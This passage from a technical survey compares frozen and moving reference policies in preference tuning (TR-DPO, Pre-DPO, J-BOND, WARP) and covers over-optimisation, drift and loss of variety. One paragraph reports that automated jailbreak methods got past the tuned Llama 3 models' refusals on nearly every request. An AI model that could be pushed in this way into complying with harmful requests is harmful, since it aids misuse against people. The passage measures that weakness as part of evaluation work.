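Their explanation is that long stages let the policy settle where small parameter changes hardly affect the reward, and that reward models tend to be more accurate there. In the Pythia run, the reward model's error on the policy's own outputs fell late in each stage, after the learned reward had stopped rising. But the benefit of replacing the reference varied. It raised the win rate against human summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for the small Pythia model, and made almost no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter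 Qwen model (82.5% and 82.0%). On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did better with a frozen reference (52.8% against 49.2%).

The theory predicts where repeated stages would end if each one finished, and it predicts the learned reward fairly well before then. It doesn't determine how much true reward a real run gains along the way.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

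Deep RL has another reason to use a moving policy anchor. Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, show that a KL penalty towards the previous policy implicitly averages Q-values. The same substitution as before explains why. If the estimate changes from stage to stage, the policy after n stages is proportional to

π₀ · exp((r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n)/β)

The exponent is n/β times the average estimate. If each estimate has an independent error of size s, the average has an error of about s/√n. A frozen reward model has the same error in every stage, so averaging doesn't reduce that error, and its contribution to the exponent keeps growing.

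Retraining the reward model between stages can restore some of this benefit, but early mistakes remain in the sum. In the three-answer example, C is about 16 times as likely as B after five stages. If a corrected reward model then gives C a score of 0, each further stage divides that ratio by 2.7, so B takes three more stages to overtake C. A new run with the original reference would favour B over C immediately.

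*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports a similar difference over four rounds of preference collection, reward-model training and RL. When each round continued from the last policy, drift compounded, and policies that had over-optimised were hard to recover. In the third and fourth rounds, their average gold reward never rose above zero. Restarting each round from the SFT model was the most reliable, especially when the reward model was trained on all the preferences collected so far, but it limited the gains from continued training. All these runs used a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001), so they mainly show the effect of each round's starting policy.

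### A fixed pull towards the starting model

A second penalty can limit the drift. If we charge κ for divergence from the starting model as well as β for divergence from the current reference, stage n + 1 maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_n) − κ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

and the exact solution changes the log-ratio to

ℓ_(n+1) = (r + β·ℓ_n) / (β + κ)

Setting ℓ_(n+1) equal to ℓ_n gives ℓ = r/κ, so the limit is

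π ∝ π₀ · exp(r/κ)

Each stage multiplies the remaining distance in ℓ by β/(β + κ), which plays the same role as the discount factor in value learning. The sequence converges for any positive κ, and the weight β affects only the speed.

With β = 1 and κ = 0.5, the three-answer example converges to the policy in the two-stage row, with a true reward of 0.32. After five stages, ℓ is 87% of the way to its limit. With κ = 0.1, the example converges to the policy after ten plain stages, which almost always answers C. A fixed pull therefore limits drift, but a developer still has to choose a κ that suits the reward model. INPO's frozen anchor and RSPO's tuned penalty, both from the previous section, limit drift this way.

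In the exact theory, a frozen reference with penalty κ would reach the same final policy as a moving one. A moving reference can still help by making updates more stable or by leading training through better regions, as in Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation runs.

A strong pull can also prevent useful learning. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared a KL penalty towards the initial model with replay, which trains again on correct solutions found earlier. The tests used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured the variety of its correct solutions and how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded. On the PantryPlan task, a penalty of β = 0.3 gave a variety score of 0.93, close to the initial model's 0.91, and a success rate of 83%. Replay scored 0.56 and 80%. On MathIR, the same penalty produced more variety than replay (0.10 against 0.04)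 but reduced the success rate to 21%, compared with 82% for replay.

The starting model's quality may explain part of this contrast. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) argues that a KL penalty preserves variety and helps generalisation when the base model is capable, but can hinder learning when it is weak. In the DPO experiments by Liu and colleagues, the Mistral model initially gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 43.5% of validation pairs. Training raised this to only 49.5% at β = 0.1, but to 60.5% at β = 0.01 and 70.4% at β = 0.005, although at β = 0.005 the model's answers got worse.

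### The loss of variety

A moving reference also makes small differences in reward more important. After n stages, the ratio between the probabilities of two answers is

π_n(y)/π_n(y′) = π₀(y)/π₀(y′) · exp(n(r(y) − r(y′))/β)

At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.1 between two answers multiplies the better answer's probability relative to the other's by 2.7 after one stage and by about 22,000 after ten. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a policy can collapse in this way by correctly optimising its objective, even with an accurate reward model and stable training.

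If two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities never changes. Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 to every correct solution and 0 to everything else, and the starting model finds one correct method nine times as often as another. The policy will keep that 9:1 ratio after any number of exact stages, so it neither collapses onto the common method nor favors the rare one. As the stages continue, wrong answers disappear and the policy approaches the starting model restricted to correct answers.

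Real policies may not reach that limit. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained bigram policies, which choose each symbol from the previous one alone, with this kind of reward. For all eight random base models, the share of valid outputs approached 1 while entropy, a measure of variety, fell towards 0. Such simple policies can't filter out invalid outputs precisely, so they become reliable by repeating a few valid ones. Language models are much more flexible, so they should do this less, but they can't filter perfectly either.

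### Results that do not carry over

A reference policy has no bootstrapped labels to stabilise, so we can't infer which copy intervals are safe for it from findings about which ones make value learning converge or diverge.

Unlike the second network in double Q-learning, a reference policy contains no independent estimate of reward, so it can't correct a reward model that overrates an answer. Lengthening the copy interval during training, which helps Q-learning, would mainly slow the drift of a reference policy. Normalisation can replace a target network, but there is no reason to expect it to keep a policy near its starting model.

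### Five predictions

1. A reference that moves very quickly should restrain the policy little more than having no penalty, and may make training less stable. How much harm this does should depend on the reward. According to Lambert, rewards that a program can verify are much less prone to over-optimisation, and the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have no KL penalty towards a reference at all.

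2. With a moving reference and no other restraint, divergence from the starting model should keep growing for as long as the policy can still gain learned reward. A slower reference should delay this growth. If drift levelled off while the learned reward was still rising steadily, the prediction would be wrong.

3. Long runs should collapse if the reward favours a few answers, and lose true quality if those answers are bad. Rewards with many ties should preserve more variety, at least in policies flexible enough to keep all the tied answers.

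4. A fixed pull towards the starting model should put a limit on drift even if another reference moves. The limit should depend on the strength of that pull and hardly at all on the moving reference's lag.

5. A frozen reference with a strong penalty should stall progress when good answers are rare under the starting model. Updating the reference should then help, but a weaker frozen penalty should achieve much of the same gain. A fair test has to compare the two at equal drift.

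## TR-DPO, which updates the reference during offline preference tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) found in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* that updating the reference policy during offline preference tuning can improve the result, even though the model learns from a stored set of answer pairs and a new reference adds no information about what people prefer. Their methods TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO add a moving reference to three existing losses. TR stands for *trust region*, a term for optimisation methods that keep each update within a limited distance of the current solution.

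### The curvature argument

DPO can reduce its loss while making the preferred answer less likely. Suppose the model gives the preferred and rejected answers a probability of 10% each, and training lowers these to 5% and 1%. The loss falls because the preferred answer is now five times as likely as the rejected one. The 14 percentage points they lost have gone to other answers, which may not appear in the data at all. In practice both probabilities usually fall, and Gorbatovski and colleagues link this shift of probability to other answers with over-optimisation.

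Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that once the probability of the preferred answers starts to fall, training has trouble reversing the decline because the loss has too little curvature. Let m be the *margin*, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss (β times the difference between the policy's log-ratio for the two answers and the reference's). A pair's weight in the gradient is σ(−m), and the second derivative of its loss with respect to m is σ(m)σ(−m). At the start of training, m is 0, the weight is 0.5 and the second derivative is 0.25. At m = 4, both are about 0.018. Copying the policy into the reference returns m to 0 and restores the curvature.

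This argument has a gap. The gradient shrinks along with the curvature, so probability should also shift away from the two answers more slowly. After a reset, the loss still depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, and training can again increase that ratio by lowering both.

IPO (identity preference optimisation) fits the argument even less well. Its loss for a pair is

(m/β − 1/(2β))²

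and the second derivative with respect to m/β is always 2. Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the curvature need not shrink. What a new reference changes in IPO is the goal. At β = 0.01, the loss is lowest when the policy's log-ratio between the two answers is 50 above the reference's, and every replacement moves that goal further away.

The third loss, KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), uses single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs. For KTO, the evidence is only experimental.

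### The update rules and a toy problem

TR-DPO uses either soft updates after every training step or hard updates every K steps. The paper writes α for the mixing rate and τ for the interval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which explains how to run TR-DPO with the training library TRL, describes a hybrid that mixes only at fixed intervals. With a mixing rate of 0.6, the lag is 0.67 steps when mixing happens at every step, but about 597 steps when it happens every 512.

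Gorbatovski and colleagues first tried both rules on a tiny decision problem. A small recurrent network chose one of three actions at each of three steps. It learned to imitate three sequences and then trained for 200 epochs on a single preference between two of them. With a frozen reference, DPO and IPO moved probability to sequences outside the pair. With τ = 0.6 or K = 8, the preferred sequence gained probability and the sequences outside the pair lost it, on average over 100 runs. KTO did not move probability outside the pair, even with a frozen reference.

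The result fits the hypothesis, but one of the sequences outside the pair was the third example that the network had learned to imitate. Moving probability from all other sequences to a single preferred one keeps it from shifting to sequences outside the pair, but also reduces variety.

### Mixed results with Pythia

The next experiments used Pythia language models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. Each model trained for one epoch on either Anthropic-HH, a set of dialogues that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, or TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 500 test prompts with those of a model trained with the same loss but a frozen reference. The table shows how often the smallest model won and lost with a moving reference on Anthropic-HH. The remaining comparisons were ties.

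| Setting | TR-DPO | TR-IPO | TR-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | 40.0% / 37.8% | 40.0% / 35.2% | 11.0% / 78.6% |
| τ = 0.6 | 42.4% / 32.4% | 43.2% / 34.4% | 37.4% / 34.4% |
| τ = 0.8 | 39.2% / 41.6% | 34.2% / 47.8% | 6.0% / 86.0% |
| K = 64 | 29.6% / 51.0% | 31.2% / 53.0% | 2.6% / 88.0% |
| K = 128 | 39.8% / 40.0% | 46.8% / 35.2% | 30.8% / 50.2% |
| K = 512 | 41.8% / 34.2% | 45.4% / 32.2% | 40.4% / 33.6% |
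| K = 1,024 | 42.8% / 34.6% | 43.4% / 35.8% | 11.8% / 79.0% |

TR-DPO and TR-IPO improved results modestly at the better settings and clearly worsened them at K = 64. TR-KTO was much less reliable, losing more than three-quarters of its comparisons in seven of the 13 settings tested. Its failure at K = 1,024 is hard to explain by lag, because the run lasted only about 1,256 steps and was ordinary KTO for the first 1,024 of them. Yet TR-KTO did well with K = 512, which replaces the reference at steps 512 and 1,024. Either KTO is very sensitive to when the reference is replaced, or some of these runs failed for unrelated reasons.

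Gorbatovski and colleagues chose τ = 0.6 and K = 512 for the larger models. With τ = 0.6, the 6.9-billion-parameter model did worse than plain DPO on both datasets. With K = 512 it did better, winning 49.4% of comparisons and losing 41.0% on TL;DR. The largest model narrowly lost to plain DPO on TL;DR with either update rule.

The TL;DR gains are surprising because a run on that dataset lasts only about 573 steps, so training with K = 512 replaces the reference only once, 61 steps before the end. The learning rate declined linearly after a short warm-up, and if it reached zero at the end, those 61 steps account for about 1.4% of the run's total learning rate. Yet TR-IPO with the 6.9-billion-parameter model won 52.5% of comparisons and lost 38.2%. A fresh reference makes the gradients larger, but some of this gap may reflect chance differences between two training runs. The paper's significance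 tests cover the choice of test prompts, not variation between runs. For the smallest model on Anthropic-HH with TR-DPO and K = 512, the paper reports both the 41.8% to 34.2% in the table above and, elsewhere, 39.8% to 36.8%, so differences of a few points mean little.

### Larger gains with Llama 3

The gains were larger with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on conversations and then trained it on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate was 18.2% for DPO, 27.3% for TR-DPO with τ = 0.8 and 27.7% with K = 32. The two kinds of update raised IPO's win rate from 14.4% to 29.5% and 28.1%, but KTO's only from 14.2% to 14.7% and 16.5%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, they raised DPO's win rate from 15.9% to 21.3% and 20.2%.

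The improvements were smaller when training started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3. TR-DPO raised the AlpacaEval score from 40.3% to 43.5% with soft updates and to 42.8% with hard ones. On Arena-Hard, soft updates added about two points and hard updates made no difference.

These comparisons probably overstate the benefit of the moving reference somewhat. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the frozen-reference scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning those methods. They also chose τ = 0.8 and K = 32 after trying a range of values on AlpacaEval itself, where mixing rates of 0.1 and 0.2 scored slightly below plain DPO. Updating the reference faster, with a mixing rate of 0.9 or an interval below 16 steps, made both training and text generation unstable.

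Still, a nine-point gain is too large to dismiss, and the models kept their general abilities. On MixEval, a collection of knowledge and reasoning tests, the models that started from the base version averaged 71.2 with DPO, 71.1 with soft updates and 71.3 with hard updates. Updating the reference lengthened DPO training by 3% to 4%.

### Quality at equal divergence

To compare the methods at equal drift, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the smallest Pythia model on Anthropic-HH at several values of β and measured each policy's divergence from the starting model. They had GPT-4 rate answers to 150 provocative prompts for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness.

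At small divergences, frozen and moving references did about equally well. As divergence grew, quality began to fall sooner with the frozen references, and the moving ones reached a higher peak. The same pattern appeared among policies with equally varied answers, as measured by self-BLEU. Lowering β reduced variety with every method. Moving the reference did not prevent divergence or the loss of variety that came with it.

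TR-DPO at β = 0.03 diverged about as far as DPO at β = 0.01. The previous section's theory predicts exactly this ratio for hard updates, because the run has three stages with K = 512, and three solved stages at 0.03 are equivalent to one at 0.01. But soft updates with τ = 0.6 also diverged about as far, even though the theory predicts a penalty 755 times weaker for them. The run was clearly much too short to reach the solution the theory predicts for soft updates, so the match for hard updates may be a coincidence.

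At the same divergence, TR-DPO left both the preferred and the rejected answers with higher probabilities than DPO did, so less probability had leaked to other text. This is good evidence that the moving reference reduces the leak, but not that curvature is the reason. TR-DPO's answers were also generally shorter than DPO's, except at τ = 0.6 with β = 0.01, where the model repeated words, a mild form of collapse.

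Better ratings did not make the models harder to misuse. Gorbatovski and colleagues attacked the Llama 3 models with two automated jailbreak methods, which rewrite harmful requests until a model complies. GPTFuzz's best single template succeeded on 97% of requests with DPO, 99% with soft TR-DPO and 98% with hard TR-DPO. The other method, ReNeLLM, succeeded every time against all nine models tested.

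### Does the reference act as a trust region?

With τ = 0.6, the reference is on average only 0.67 steps old, so there is very little distance between it and the policy for a trust region to limit. Suppose training raises a pair's log-ratio by 0.1 at each step, or about 126 over the whole run. The reference then trails the policy by 0.067, so at β = 0.05 the margin is 0.0033 and the pair's weight is 0.499. Every pair would get nearly the same weight, however well the policy already ranked it. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize TR-DPO in *Pre-DPO*, arguing that frequent updates make the weights more alike and can weaken the restraint on the policy.

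If the weights are nearly constant, the choice of loss that produces them should hardly matter. IPO's gradient would also stay close to its starting value, because its target would keep moving ahead as the policy approached it. The AlpacaEval scores for Llama 3 fit this prediction well.

| Setting | Lag by formula (steps) | TR-DPO | TR-IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | – | 18.2 | 14.4 |
| τ = 0.1 | 9 | 17.2 | 15.1 |
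| τ = 0.4 | 1.5 | 19.4 | 18.9 |
| τ = 0.6 | 0.67 | 23.0 | 22.4 |
| τ = 0.8 | 0.25 | 27.3 | 29.5 |
| K = 256 | 128 | 20.3 | 19.3 |
| K = 128 | 64 | 21.7 | 21.6 |
| K = 64 | 32 | 24.3 | 25.4 |
| K = 32 | 16 | 27.7 | 28.1 |
| K = 16 | 8 | 26.4 | 25.1 |

The two losses differ by an average of 0.8 points across all 13 settings with a moving reference, including four not shown here, which is about the standard error of a single score.

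But the lags in the table don't predict the scores. TR-DPO scored 17.2 with a mixing rate of τ = 0.1 and 26.4 with an interval of 16 steps, though the two settings have similar lags. The weights should barely change even over 9 steps, so all the soft updates should have given about the same result. Instead, at τ = 0.1 both losses gave scores close to those with a frozen reference, as if the reference had hardly moved.

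With τ = 0.6 on Pythia, the model repeated words at β = 0.01 but not at higher values. This is also puzzling because, if every pair has the same weight, β only rescales the gradient, and the Adam optimiser largely cancels such rescaling. The soft reference therefore seems to have restrained the policy more than its nominal lag implies.

Rounding might be the cause. Fine-tuning changes each weight very little, and in a 16-bit format a tenth of that change can round to zero. The reference would then trail much further behind than the formula implies, especially at low mixing rates. This is speculation, but it would make the soft and hard results comparable. With Llama 3, mixing rates from 0.6 to 0.8 score about as well as intervals from 128 down to 32 steps. With the smallest Pythia model on TL;DR, τ = 0.7 won 37.8% of comparisons and lost 51.2%, while K = 128 won 36.8% and lost 49.8%.

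On that reading, one mechanism could explain both successes. Updating the reference gradually loosens the restraint on the policy, which helps up to a point and then does harm. This explanation fails if the soft references really were less than a step old, because K = 64 would then restrain the policy more than τ = 0.6 does, yet on Anthropic-HH K = 64 lost heavily and τ = 0.6 won.

How far to loosen the constraint also depends on the model. Replacing Pythia's reference 19 times on Anthropic-HH (K = 64) made its answers worse, while 14 replacements gave Llama 3 its best TR-DPO score. Removing the reference altogether can also lower scores. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with Mistral-7B, a version of DPO with no reference scored 12.8 on AlpacaEval, against 16.3 for DPO with a well-chosen β. Its answers were also about twice as long, at 745 tokens against 359.

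### Later tests on language models

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) tested hard updates on DS-R1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with preference pairs from the model's own answers. DPO with a frozen reference scored 50. Replacing the reference every 2,000 steps raised the score to 68. Replacing it every 1,000 or 500 steps raised the score to 71, and every 200 steps to 73. SimPO, which replaces the reference with the average log-probability per token, scored 75.

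Replacing the reference more often never lowered the score in these runs, which suggests that the frozen reference was limiting the policy. The comparison doesn't include a frozen reference with a smaller β, so it doesn't show whether a weaker penalty would have done as well. SimPO scored higher, but its divergence from the reference grew 214-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for DPO.

Slow updates have much smaller effects. *TUR-DPO* (2026), a paper on a DPO variant that accounts for uncertainty in the preferences, compared a frozen reference with a moving average at a setting of 0.995. If 0.995 is the share kept, τ is 0.005 and the lag is 199 steps. The moving average added 0.4 points on both a mathematics and a question-answering test. It also slightly improved calibration, the match between the models' confidence and their accuracy.

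*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) criticizes TR-DPO for updating the reference without a criterion for when an update is useful. The policy may then drift further than its gain in quality justifies. The paper's method, ε-DPO, instead adjusts β separately for each preference pair.

### Degeneration in image models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and a version of DPO can tune them on people's choices between pairs of images. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) applied hard reference updates to one such model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. In a 1,000-step run, replacing the reference every 32 steps made the model lose its ability to produce plausible images. Intervals of 64 and 128 steps did less damage.

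Kang and colleagues suggest that replacing the reference frequently moves it quickly away from the pretrained model. Once the reference produces poor images, staying close to it no longer protects the policy. They considered adding a second penalty to keep the policy close to the pretrained model but feared that it would hinder exploration, so they limited how far the reference could move instead. Their method estimates how far the reference has moved by comparing its training loss with the pretrained model's on a few preferred images. When the difference passes a threshold, the method freezes the reference for the rest of the run.

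This fixed the degeneration and made the results much less sensitive to the copy interval. Five automatic scorers compared each tuned model's images with the pretrained model's, and the average win rate was 69.4% with a frozen reference and 76.8% with the restrained moving one. Also changing how training treats different noise levels raised it to 78.8%.

The results depend on the threshold, though. The full method gave 74.8% at one-fifth of the chosen threshold and 71.5% at five times it. A threshold that is too low freezes the reference before it has moved far enough to help, and one that is too high lets the reference deteriorate before freezing it. After the freeze, training is ordinary DPO with a newer reference, so β again limits how far the policy can move from it.

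Weakening the penalty for moving away from a frozen reference did not have the same effect. When Kang and colleagues cut β from 5,000 to 1,000, the win rate stayed at about 69.5%. Resetting the reference to the pretrained model whenever it passed the threshold gave 69.6%. They tried only one lower value of β, so a better one may exist, but the result agrees with the Pythia comparison at equal divergence. The full method helped other losses much less, adding 1.1 points to a diffusion version of KTO and 0.6 to DSPO, another preference-tuning method.

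### The reference as a guide in Pre-DPO

Pan and colleagues start from the observation that in DPO the reference sets the weight of each training pair. The weight is

σ( β log [π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] − β log [π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x)] )

When the policy and the reference start out identical, every weight is 0.5. A different reference can raise some weights and lower others from the first step. Suppose the reference's log-ratio is 20 higher than the policy's on one pair and 20 lower on another. At β = 0.05, the first pair has a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27.

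Pre-DPO uses this to favour pairs that the model can learn. It first tunes the starting model with DPO or SimPO, then uses the tuned model as the reference for a second run of DPO, which begins from the original starting model and uses the same data. In the second run, pairs that the first run learned well get high weights, and pairs that it failed to learn or that conflict with the rest get low ones. The reference thus pulls the policy towards the tuned model, whereas the usual reference keeps it near the starting model.

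Pan and colleagues tested Pre-DPO on Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion. On average, it added 2.5 points to the length-controlled AlpacaEval score and 2.6 points to the Arena-Hard score. The largest AlpacaEval gain was from 13.1 to 18.1, for the Llama base model with a SimPO-tuned reference.

Pre-DPO needs two training runs, so the paper also tests ordinary DPO with a second epoch. The instruction-tuned Llama model scored 36.3 after one epoch of DPO, 35.2 after two and 39.3 with Pre-DPO, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. The guide works best on data it was trained on. When the dataset was split in half, a guide trained on the same half as the new policy led to scores of 13.9 for one half and 14.1 for the other. A guide trained on the opposite half led to 12.9 and 13.8, the second of which is no better than plain DPO's 13.9.

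A stronger model from elsewhere can also serve as the reference, but it doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues raised Mistral-7B's AlpacaEval score from 16.3 to 20.3 by using a more capable Mistral model as its reference. The same reference lowered Tulu 2's score from 10.5 to 7.9. They suspect that the reference has to be similar to the model being trained. Pre-DPO meets this condition by deriving its reference from the same starting model.

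In exact theory, Pre-DPO has the same solution as a hard update between two stages, because the solution depends on the reference and not on where training begins. If the guide comes from DPO with penalty β₁ and the second run uses β₂, the final policy is

π ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β₁ + r/β₂)

For the Llama base model, the best values were β₁ = 0.005 and β₂ = 0.05, together equivalent to a single penalty of about 0.0045. The new optimum is only slightly further from the starting model than the guide's optimum, yet the AlpacaEval score rose from 10.5 to 12.5. The weaker overall penalty therefore probably doesn't explain the gain, which more likely comes from the order and emphasis with which the model learns the pairs in the second run.

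## J-BOND, WARP and DAR, online tuning with averaged anchors

TR-DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, usually for one pass. In online tuning, the policy generates new answers throughout training and a reward model scores them. A run can therefore last for thousands of steps, which gives a moving reference much more time to drift. In 2024, Google DeepMind published two online methods, J-BOND and WARP, whose reference is a moving average of the policy's weights. DAR, a 2026 method, instead averages the log-probabilities of the starting model and the current policy.

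### Imitating the best of N answers

In *best-of-N sampling*, a model generates N answers to a prompt and returns the one a reward model scores highest. This works well, but each reply takes N times as much compute to generate. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy to produce answers of the same quality in one attempt.

Let F(y) be the share of the reference's answers that score no higher than answer y. If each individual answer is rare, best-of-N sampling produces y with probability

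π_N(y) ≈ π_ref(y) · N · F(y)^(N−1)

because y can be any of the N samples and none of the other N − 1 may beat it. This is also the optimal policy for a KL-penalised objective with reward log F(y) and β = 1/(N − 1). Taking more samples therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty, from β = 1 at N = 2 to β = 1/15 at N = 16.

The reward log F(y) depends only on how answers rank, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the reward harder to exploit than raw scores. But it doesn't protect against exploitation when the reward model wrongly ranks a bad answer first.

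### How repetition compounds

A large N takes a lot of compute during training too, so Sessa and colleagues use a small N and repeat the process. Once the policy has learned to imitate the best of N answers from the reference, it becomes the new reference. The best of N answers falls at or below a given reward level only if all N do, so one round turns F into F^N. A second round turns that into F^(N²), and M rounds of best-of-N are equivalent to one round of best-of-N^M, so ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to one round of best-of-1,024.

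Ten rounds here reduce the penalty from 1 to 1/1,023, whereas ten exact stages with a fixed reward would reduce it to 1/10. The penalty falls faster here because each round ranks answers against a better reference. In terms of the original ranks, the reward is log F in the first round, 2 log F in the second and 4 log F in the third, for a total of (2^M − 1) log F after M rounds.

The divergence from the starting model grows much more slowly than this suggests. For best-of-N it is log N − (N − 1)/N, so M rounds of best-of-2 give

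M log 2 − 1 + 2^(−M)

which is 0.19 after one round and 5.9 after ten. Each further round adds about 0.69. In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards, drift grew with the square of the number of stages. It grows more slowly here because log F can't exceed zero, so the best answers have little left to gain over each other.

Linear drift can still lead to a policy that often gives bad answers. Suppose the reward model ranks first the one-in-a-million nonsensical answer from the discussion of preference games. One round only doubles its probability, but after 20 rounds the policy gives it 65% of the time.

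Sessa and colleagues tested repetition by training T5, an older Google language model, to summarise news articles. With a frozen reference and N set to 4, 8 or 16, the reward levelled off, soonest for the smallest N. When they replaced the reference every 1,000 steps and used N = 2 or 4, the reward kept rising. The two approaches performed about equally well at equal divergence from the starting model, so in this experiment moving the reference increased the reward by letting the policy diverge further.

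### J-BOND and its anchor

J-BOND is the practical version of this method, with N = 2 and a moving-average anchor. For each prompt, it samples one answer from the policy and two from the anchor. It then trains the policy in two ways, with equal weight:

- It raises the probability of the better anchor answer, as in supervised fine-tuning.
- It applies RL to the policy's own answer, with a reward of −log 16 (about −2.77) if that answer scores below both anchor answers and 0 otherwise. A KL penalty towards the anchor is part of this step.

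The number 16 makes the average reward correct for an answer of median quality. Such an answer loses to both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so its average reward is (−log 16)/4 ≈ −0.69, which equals log 0.5, the value of log F at the median.

The imitation and RL parts together reduce the KL divergence between the policy and its best-of-2 target in both directions. The imitation part penalises the policy for missing answers that the target often gives, which helps preserve variety. The RL part penalises it for giving answers that the target rarely gives, and Sessa and colleagues warn that using this part alone can cause collapse.

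One experiment on Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, compared a soft anchor with τ = 0.02 against a hard one replaced every 50 steps. The learned reward rose equally fast in both runs, but the soft-anchor run diverged much less from the starting model. The soft anchor lagged by 49 steps and the hard one by about 25. Yet the exact theory for a fixed reward predicts the same pace for both, since each weakens the penalty by a factor of about 1 + T/50 after T steps.

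That theory also predicts that both runs pass through the same policies, so it can't explain the lower divergence. Sessa and colleagues credit the soft anchor with reducing variance. A hard update copies the policy's random errors at that moment, while a soft update averages many of them out. Errors that don't affect the reward still add to the divergence. The soft anchor also lagged further behind the policy, which may have helped. The experiment didn't test a hard anchor with the same lag, which would need an interval of 99 steps between updates.

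Sessa and colleagues ran further tests on the smaller Gemma 2B. They compared mixing rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, which give lags of 99, 19 and 9 steps. As expected, the reward rose faster when the anchor moved faster. They also added an extra KL penalty with weights γ of 0.5, 1 and 2. A larger γ slowed the drift from the starting model and gave more reward for the same divergence.

This extra penalty is measured against the moving anchor, so it can slow drift but not stop it. Suppose each round minimises KL(π ‖ π₂) + γ · KL(π ‖ anchor), where π₂ is the best-of-2 target. The solution is proportional to the anchor times F^(1/(1+γ)), which amounts to best-of-1.5 at γ = 1 and best-of-1.33 at γ = 2. Ten rounds then act like best-of-58 or best-of-18 instead of best-of-1,024, but the equivalent best-of number still grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

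Sessa and colleagues also compared J-BOND on Gemma 7B with REINFORCE, a simple RL algorithm, run with a frozen reference and β from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND achieved a higher reward than any REINFORCE run at the same divergence. Its divergence from the starting model increased linearly throughout training, as it would with exact rounds of best-of-2.

The BOND paper presents it as an advantage of J-BOND that developers needn't choose a level of regularisation in advance. But the length of the run then sets that level, so developers still have to decide when to stop. Google used J-BOND to tune the Gemma 1.1 models, and the 7B version outperformed Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct in safety and instruction following. Tuning with a moving anchor, and no fixed pull towards the original model, can therefore produce a useful model, at least in a run of suitable length.

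### The moving anchor in WARP

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) averages weights at three points in training. Each RL run uses a moving average of its own weights as its anchor. The method then merges several runs into one model and moves that model part of the way back towards the one the runs started from. Another iteration can start from the result.

The anchor experiments used REINFORCE on Gemma 7B for up to 9,000 steps. With a frozen reference, the learned reward soon levelled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and reached about −0.46 for β = 0.01. Without a penalty, the reward rose very quickly, but the divergence from the starting model reached 200 after about 1,000 steps and Ramé and colleagues stopped the run.

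A moving anchor with β = 0.1 avoided both problems. Its reward rose past the level where the frozen runs stalled, and training could continue for the full 9,000 steps. At low divergence, the frozen reference with β = 0.01 did equally well. This supports part of the fifth prediction, that a weaker frozen penalty can achieve much of the gain from a moving reference, but the moving reference eventually reached a higher reward.

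The speed of this anchor is uncertain because the paper gives τ as 0.01 in its general set-up and 0.1 for this experiment. The run took at least nine times as long as the unpenalised one to reach a divergence of 200, if it got there at all. By the earlier drift formula, to slow the run that much the penalty would have to close about 8% of the gap to the anchor at every step if τ was 0.01, and 89% if it was 0.1. The value of 0.01 therefore seems more plausible, though the formula assumes a constant push from the reward.

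### Merging policies

Ramé and colleagues usually merge two policies trained with the same settings but with the prompts in a different order. They merge each policy's *task vector*, which is its weights after RL minus its weights before. The task vectors of separate runs are nearly at right angles, so a plain average of two is only about 0.71 times as long as either one. *Spherical interpolation* preserves the length. For two vectors at right angles, it adds 0.71 times each instead of 0.5 times each.

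Splitting each task vector into a part that both runs share and a random part helps explain the effect. The vectors are nearly at right angles, so the shared part must be fairly small. Plain averaging leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the random part to 0.71 of its length. Spherical interpolation enlarges the shared part by 41% and leaves the random part at about its original length.

If the shared part produces most of the reward, plain averaging should mainly reduce divergence and spherical interpolation should mainly raise the reward. Ramé and colleagues found this pattern. Spherical interpolation gave a higher reward than either original policy, with slightly more divergence, and merging up to five policies further improved the trade-off between reward and divergence.

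### Interpolation back to the initial model

The last step of WARP moves the merged weights θ_merged back towards the initial weights θ_init:

θ = (1 − η) θ_init + η θ_merged

At η = 1 this is the merged model, and at η = 0 it is the initial one. For small changes in the weights, the reward gain grows roughly in proportion to the change and the KL divergence grows roughly with its square, so the model at η = 0.3 should keep about 30% of the merged model's reward gain with about 9% of its divergence. Ramé and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the divergence is at most 30% of the merged model's, assuming that the model's outputs depend linearly on its weights.

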